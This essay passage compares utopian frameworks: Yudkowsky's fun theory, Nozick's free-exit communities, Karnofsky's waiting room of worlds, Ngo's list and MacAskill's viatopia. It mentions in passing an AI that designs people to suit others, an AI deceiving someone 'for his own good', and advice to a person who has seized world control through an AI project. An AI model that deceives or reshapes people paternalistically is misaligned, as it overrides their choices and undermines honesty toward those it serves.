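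Some of the other laws have a weaker claim of this kind. Under law 5, people should not become smarter faster than they can absorb, and someone whose mind changed too fast might be unable to explain why she gave up her old beliefs. Law 21 keeps people in one another's company, and Yudkowsky required the extrapolated people to grow up together. He also doubted that extrapolating each person separately would work for infants, since nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult. An AI that followed only the infant's wishes might produce a sort of super-infant. Even novelty matters to some extent, because a person who was perfectly satisfied with her first opinion would have no reason to examine another. But this justifies only enough curiosity to consider new arguments, which is much less than law 4 requires.

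Anyone can claim that their favourite value, such as prayer or exercise, is a condition for thinking clearly. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the al-Qaeda programmers suggests testing whether people who expect to disagree about the conclusion would still want the condition to apply to each other. Protection from manipulation passes easily because neither side wants a third party to rig the other's thinking, but a requirement to whittle flutes fails. Requiring everyone to hear opposing arguments is a harder case, because people who believe that certain ideas corrupt will want to keep others away from them. Forethought notes that people may accept reflection only if it can never lead them away from some starting belief, such as a particular religion. Such people would reject a requirement to hear opposing arguments, and builders who imposed it would be overruling them before the extrapolation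 began.

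## Do frameworks that fix only rules or process do better?

People who can't agree on which arguments everyone should hear might still agree to live apart. Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the experience machine, by proposing a "framework for utopia" in which groups could found communities on any ideals they liked. The only rules for everyone would be that nobody may force a way of life on others or stop them from leaving. The framework has no rule about novelty, difficulty or friendship, so it seems to leave far more open than fun theory does.

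### Worlds that people can leave

Most of Nozick's book defends a minimal state, whose only functions are to protect people against force, theft and fraud and to enforce their contracts. He admitted that this seems unexciting compared with what utopian writers imagined, and wondered whether anyone would fight for it. To find out what it lacked, he asked what "the best possible world" could mean when the world that suits one person best would not suit another.

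Nozick answered with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you would like to live in, along with its inhabitants. Each inhabitant can stay or leave for a world of their own imagining, whose inhabitants can do the same. If this process ever produces a world that everyone in it chooses to stay in, that world is stable, meaning that none of its members can think of another lasting world they would rather join. He called a world an "association" if its members are free to leave and an "east-berlin" if some are not.

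You can't rule a stable world as a tyrant, because your subjects would move to a copy of it without you. The other members will keep you only if they gain at least as much from your presence as they give up to have you. They also can't offer you much less than you are worth to them, because another world could offer you more. Nozick inferred that people would receive roughly what they contribute, as workers do in economists' models of a competitive market, unless everyone in a world agreed on another principle, such as equal shares.

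Nozick did not show that any stable worlds exist. Suppose a community of n people produces n² units of happiness and shares them equally. Each member gets n, so someone in a community of 100 would be better off in a community of 200, and no community would stop growing. Nozick thought stability was more likely because people can gain a great deal from others' company without the others losing anything. He expected them to choose companions whose talents were equal to their own but different, since "No one will choose to be a queen bee." If he was right, people's own choices would produce some of what Yudkowsky's laws about rivals and other people recommend, without anyone having to impose it.

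The thought experiment has to restrict which minds you can imagine, because otherwise you could imagine people who want nothing more than to be your slaves and would never leave. Nozick therefore ruled out imagining people who, to your knowledge, are bound to prefer your world or to obey somebody in it. The AI in Yudkowsky's story of the failed utopia does much what Nozick ruled out when it creates women to suit the men on Mars. Forbidding this in a thought experiment would not stop people who could redesign minds from doing it, to themselves as well as to others. Someone's choice to stay when they are free to leave is good evidence that the life suits them only if nobody has altered them to suit the life.

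### From the model to real communities

Nozick knew that the real world is far from his model. Nobody can conjure up ideal companions, and too few people may want the community you want. Communities can attack one another. Learning about other communities takes effort, moving costs money, and some communities will try to keep their members from learning about the alternatives. He still thought that a varied set of communities would let more people come close to the life they wanted than any single society could. He listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra, Emma Goldman and about thirty others, and asked readers to describe the one society that would be best for all of them.

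The communities may restrict their own members' freedom. A kibbutz may require its members to share equally, and another community may limit which books its members read, although Nozick thought a state had no right to impose either rule on everybody. He also sorted utopians by how they would treat people who disagree. Some would force everyone into their pattern, some would only try to persuade everyone, and some would be content with a community of their own. He expected only the first group to oppose the framework. Ralf Bader notes in *The framework for utopia* that even they could live among themselves exactly as they wished, and would lose only the power to impose their ideals on others.

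Scott Alexander described a modern version of such a framework in 2014. In it, people who disagree about how to live settle separate islands of an archipelago, while a common government keeps the islands from attacking one another and protects everyone's freedom to leave.

### Trying communities out

Nozick also defended the framework to readers who think one kind of society is best for everybody, since somebody would still have to find out what it is. He compared designing that society to cavemen planning the best society for all time, and asked whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. He preferred to start with many candidates and filter out the bad ones, because someone who can't describe the ideal may still know what would make a candidate unacceptable. In the framework, people do the filtering by living in communities, changing what they dislike and leaving if that fails.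 As communities improve, people become choosier and founders have better examples to copy. People also remember what earlier communities tried and can revive it when circumstances change.

Nozick insisted that people must actually live in the communities, not just simulate them on a computer. Fun theory looks weak by this standard, because Yudkowsky arrived at most of the laws by imagining worlds and asking himself and his readers how they felt about them. Alicorn found faults in several laws just by reading them, and people who had lived under the laws for a year would presumably find more. But imagination can also rule out some worlds with much less effort than living in them. People can reject the Reverend Hawes's golden city, for example, without spending a century there.

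Nozick's filter removes communities that people leave, but a community can keep people for bad reasons. Suppose two equally pleasant communities each lose 1% of their members to the other every year. Then one stops telling its members about the outside, and its losses fall to 0.1%. The populations settle when the secretive community is ten times as large as the other, with about 91% of the people, because equal numbers then move each way.

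A community could also come to dominate by having many children and settling every empty planet. It would eventually hold most of the resources, even if few outsiders chose to join. Yudkowsky thought Hanson too easily accepted a similar future of frontier settlers. Nozick's central authority would stop such a community from conquering its neighbours but wouldn't limit its growth.

### The price of leaving

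Nozick conceded that telling people to leave a community they dislike is a weaker answer than telling them not to join. Communities change, and a person who has spent much of his life in one has friends there. Nozick suggested that people could join under a contract requiring the community to compensate them if it changes in specified ways. They could use the money to move.

Bader thinks these costs weaken the argument for a minimal state. People who stay because moving is too expensive may not have found their best community, and a larger state that made moving easier might bring them closer to utopia. People might also stay because they have false beliefs about the alternatives, are weak-willed, or could only do better if many of them moved together.

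Advanced technology could make transport and information nearly free, but people who left a community would still lose friends, a shared history and unfinished work, which are largely what laws 12 and 21 recommend. Someone who spends his days on unconnected amusements would lose very little by leaving. So leaving a community that has turned bad is hardest for the people whose lives there were going best by Yudkowsky's standards.

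The framework also lets people give up their freedom to leave. Nozick thought that a free system would even allow someone to sell himself into slavery. Bader sees a conflict, because anyone in the thought experiment can leave if his preferences change, but Nozick's theory of rights lets a community hold a member to a contract he now regrets. Bader also notes that the thought experiment considers only whether the present members want to stay. A community that had brainwashed or killed its dissenters would pass this test. Nozick's theory of rights forbids both, but he meant the utopian argument to support the minimal state without relying on that theory. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on a libertarian blog, reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas also denies that the framework and the minimal state are equivalent.

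Children don't choose their community. Nozick wrote that somebody must make sure they know about the alternatives, but he recognized that a strict community might not want its children to hear of a sexually free one a hundred miles away, and he left the problem unsolved. *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, on the same blog, argues against a law on education because the state might use it to teach its own views on disputed questions. The post proposes letting adults whose parents neglected their education sue them for damages. It argues that such suits would be rare, since a community that has to trade for food and medicine needs members with skills to sell.

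These are weak protections. Somebody whose parents taught him nothing about the outside world may never find out that he can sue, and money won't give him back his childhood. The point about trade also fails in the world fun theory was written for, where machines could supply every need and a community could survive even if its children learned nothing. Nozick's "genetic supermarket" could leave children even less protected. In it, prospective parents choose their children's traits within moral limits, so that no central planner fixes what people will be like. If parents could choose temperament in detail, they could have a child who was always content at home and never wanted to leave, despite knowing about every alternative and being free to go.

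### Why described utopias put people off

Nozick refused to guess what life in his framework would be like, and this may help make it appealing. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky reported asking several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, some taken from existing writings and some his own, on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. The best-rated one, which Karnofsky found similar to Nozick's, gave people freedom to buy, sell and do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with others, in a world where everyone could afford what they wanted. Its success surprised him, because most respondents were on the political left, and a utopia he had centred on government did very badly.

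The result is weaker evidence for freedom than it appears, because the winning description also included happiness, fulfillment and strong friendships for everyone, and respondents may have liked those more than the freedom. They rated single improvements much higher, giving at least 4.5 to "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial or sexual discrimination.

Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, which people need for jokes, hope and much of their friendship. He thinks they sound homogeneous because a writer who describes a daily routine seems to impose it on everyone, and alien because people value many things about their present lives that no description can include. In the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, people work about four hours a day and spend the rest on art, science and tennis. Karnofsky found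 each sentence of a summary attractive, yet he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. Yudkowsky also blamed dull utopias on how people imagine them, and he advised them to picture an ordinary day. If Karnofsky is right, that advice will help with dullness but may make the homogeneity worse, because an ordinary day has to belong to a particular person.

Karnofsky adds that staying abstract also has a drawback, since a utopia made only of freedom is hard to picture and so not very inspiring. In *Visualizing Utopia* he therefore described a range of worlds instead of one. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, and perhaps without other plainly bad things such as hunger. In the most radical, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. Between them is a world where nobody has to work to live, and people make art, games and scientific discoveries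 far more ambitious than ours. A "song", for example, might take a listener through fifty years of a simulated life, including a marriage that slowly fails, and end when the listener walks into a bar and hears the one piece of music that fits the moment. People in this world still compete, argue about taste and get jealous. In another version, meditation and similar practices have made them much calmer, and Karnofsky found that version slightly duller.

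He then put these four worlds behind four doors. Everyone starts in a waiting room and chooses a door and a way to reconsider. One person might always remember that she can come back by silently reciting a code. Another might forget the waiting room but find himself there again after ten years, free to resume his life or pick another door. Anybody can design a new world and add it to the list.

Yudkowsky struggled with the problem that an easy way out can spoil a challenge if it is always visible. In the version with forgetting, the person would not know about the way out for ten years, and he would have chosen that ignorance himself, unlike someone whom an AI deceives for his own good. Forgetting could even make bliss less of a trap, provided that the mind that returns to the waiting room is the one that went in, because someone still in bliss would presumably go straight back. Someone who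 relied on a code to leave would probably never recite it.

Karnofsky expects people to improve the world gradually, with different people trying different things, and did not propose to build the waiting room. For instance, many people might become much calmer, while others might decide that this makes life less interesting and choose not to. He is relying on something like Nozick's filter, without the formal communities.

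### What individual choice leaves out

A person can choose to go somewhere new, but she can't make that choice for her friends. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, observed in 2020 that people who hope to improve humanity with technology mostly discuss traits of individuals, such as intelligence, happiness and long life. When asked what makes their lives meaningful, most people put relationships first. Novels such as *Walden Two* imagine reorganised societies but usually ignore what technology could do. Ngo therefore divided his own list of possible improvements among individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole.

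Ngo's section on relationships includes some changes that only groups can make. He hoped society would get as good at ending loneliness as it has been at solving engineering problems, partly by teaching people how to be good friends, a skill hardly anyone teaches now. Children would get to know many adults besides their parents. Friends who lived for thousands of years could part without fearing that they would never meet again. People would measure success on many different scales, so that nobody was at the bottom of all of them. Ngo borrowed the idea of pleasant surprises from Yudkowsky. He also wanted guardrails to keep people from ruining very long lives.

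He was less confident that any of this would come with wealth. People who can meet their needs in less time can be more individualistic and spend more time competing for status. He said he did not know how to solve this. His worry supports law 21. It also counts against a framework of free exit, which lets people leave bad company but does little to help them build good company.

Ngo's list specifies a lot about the future, but as separate hopes that a reader can accept one at a time. He kept another list of changes where he didn't know which direction was better, including more or less privacy, merging minds, letting people redesign themselves, pure pleasure, and letting humanity's values drift. He was also unsure how far a utopia should unite people around common aims, since a united society has to enforce its norms, for example by shunning people who break them. Yudkowsky had answers to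 some of these questions, and by leaving them open Ngo avoided imposing his own tastes. But a society will end up with some level of privacy and some rule about redesigning minds, even if nobody chooses them.

### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill would leave such questions to people better placed to answer them. He wants to aim for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, in which a society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody in it can yet say what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still know that a good education will help. MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity would work out what a good future is. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia.

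MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. Utopians choose a final state and aim for it, and later generations have usually found their choices appalling. Supporters of what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopia fix only the most urgent problems, one at a time. MacAskill thinks this would not be enough if superintelligence brought many huge problems at once. For example, somebody would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down until people are wiser, and solving one problem at a time gives no way to decide which matters more.

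His provisional list starts with things that would help a society whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. To help society choose its direction well, he adds that a wide range of futures should stay possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win in the long run, and decisions should help people get what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

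One reader replied that regulated markets might already be the best route to viatopia, if governments prevented any one superintelligence from dominating and taxed harm to others. Another objected that the economic theorems behind this idea guarantee only that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, which could be true even if billions of people lived in poverty. The first reader agreed that redistribution would be needed too. He also asked for cases where aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions than aiming for protopia, since people solving urgent problems already want the goods on MacAskill's list.

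Judging whether a society is "on track" also requires some idea of where it should be going. Higher ground helps lost travellers wherever they want to go, but abundance may not be so neutral if Ngo is right that it weakens the ties between people. MacAskill himself argues that most futures fall far short of the best, so a society could have everything on the list and still be heading somewhere mediocre. People might also live in viatopia for centuries, so their lives in the meantime matter too, and the list could describe a rich, safe and thoughtful society whose members were bored and had few friends.

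### Four tests

| Proposal | What it fixes | How people can revise it | Bland or degrading futures | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | No force between communities; freedom to leave | They move, or change their community | People may choose them | A central authority whose form he left open |
| Karnofsky's four doors | A choice of world and a way to reconsider | They choose again, or add a door | People may choose them, but can arrange a second look | Whoever runs the worlds |
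| Ngo's list | Many directions of improvement | They argue; nobody has to obey it | It counts loneliness and suffering as failures, but leaves bliss undecided | Nobody, apart from social norms |
| Viatopia | Safety, abundance and good collective reasoning | The society can change course | They depend on what people conclude | Institutions that MacAskill has not yet described |
| Fun theory | Learning, effort, mutual need and control over one's life | They reflect and reject a law | It rejects most of them | Nobody, unless someone builds the laws into an AI |

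Nozick fixes the least content, but he thought the voluntary character of his framework should be permanent, even as its details changed with experience. People could still sign away their own freedom, and if everyone did so, the framework would stop operating until their children came of age. MacAskill has a similar difficulty, because if his institutions are hard to overturn, they will also be hard to correct when they are wrong.

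These proposals do worst on bland and degrading futures. Nozick wrote that under his system "people are free to stagnate if they wish". If everyone freely chose uniform bliss, neither he nor the keeper of the waiting room would have grounds to object, and MacAskill would have grounds only if the way people decided had gone wrong. Fun theory at least gives a reason to think such a future would be a loss, even if no one living in it would agree.

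All of these frameworks have a problem with enforcement. In Karnofsky's utopia, people who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince those who have chosen to forget it, so whoever runs it must control what people can learn. Nozick's central authority must be strong enough to protect every dissenter from every community, and he had nothing special to add to the usual ideas about checks and balances.

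*So you've taken over the world* considers how anybody could get from absolute power to an arrangement like these. Its imagined reader runs an AI project, has seized control of the world to avert a disaster, and has to decide what to do next. It advises appointing a council within a day, in case the ruler dies or goes mad, and guaranteeing important rights within a month. The ruler should avoid permanent commitments and include a way to undo any that are necessary. Honest advice will be hard to get, because people are afraid to upset someone so powerful. Giving up power too quickly could lead to terrible mistakes, but keeping it does more harm every day. This is a fuller answer than Hanson gave when Yudkowsky told him that the ring was already in his hand, although it too is mostly about how to stop being in charge.

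### What each would allow

Under free exit, Peer could carve table legs forever, although this would break the law of novelty. A town could hand all its planning to a kind AI, against law 13, and its residents could take artificial lovers, against law 21. A shop could sell brain editing to anyone who walked in, against law 18. Nozick would not even let the wider society require people to wait or hear a warning before they joined a strange new community, because he did not think it had any right to correct their decisions for their own good.

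Fun theory would allow some things that Nozick ruled out. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might ban textbooks on the most dangerous kinds of self-modification, and nobody could escape such a ban by moving. Keeping vastly superior minds away from people's pursuits, as law 14 suggests, could mean stopping people from becoming one. Nozick would have seen both as violations of rights, however many people benefited. He still held this view near the end of his life, writing in 2001 that a society should use force only to uphold an "ethics of respect", a set of rights not to have certain things done to you, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*.

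Nozick's framework could contain a community that adopted all 31 laws, as long as its members joined freely. Some of the laws would work well there, since people could whittle their own flutes, agree not to reveal surprises, and work hard at things machines could do. Other laws would not work if only one community followed them. A restriction on brain editing protects few people if a neighbouring community sells it, and a mind the size of a planet could overshadow its neighbours without breaking any of Nozick's rules.

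Law 21 would be hard to keep in either system. Suppose a woman decides to leave the community for a world of constant bliss, and her oldest friend wants her to stay. Bader points out that if a community can't survive without a particular member, forcing her to stay could leave more people in the community they think best. Nozick would let her go, because she has a right to leave unless she has agreed otherwise. Yudkowsky would think both friends were losing something, but he admitted he had no argument that should bind her, so he would have to let her go too.
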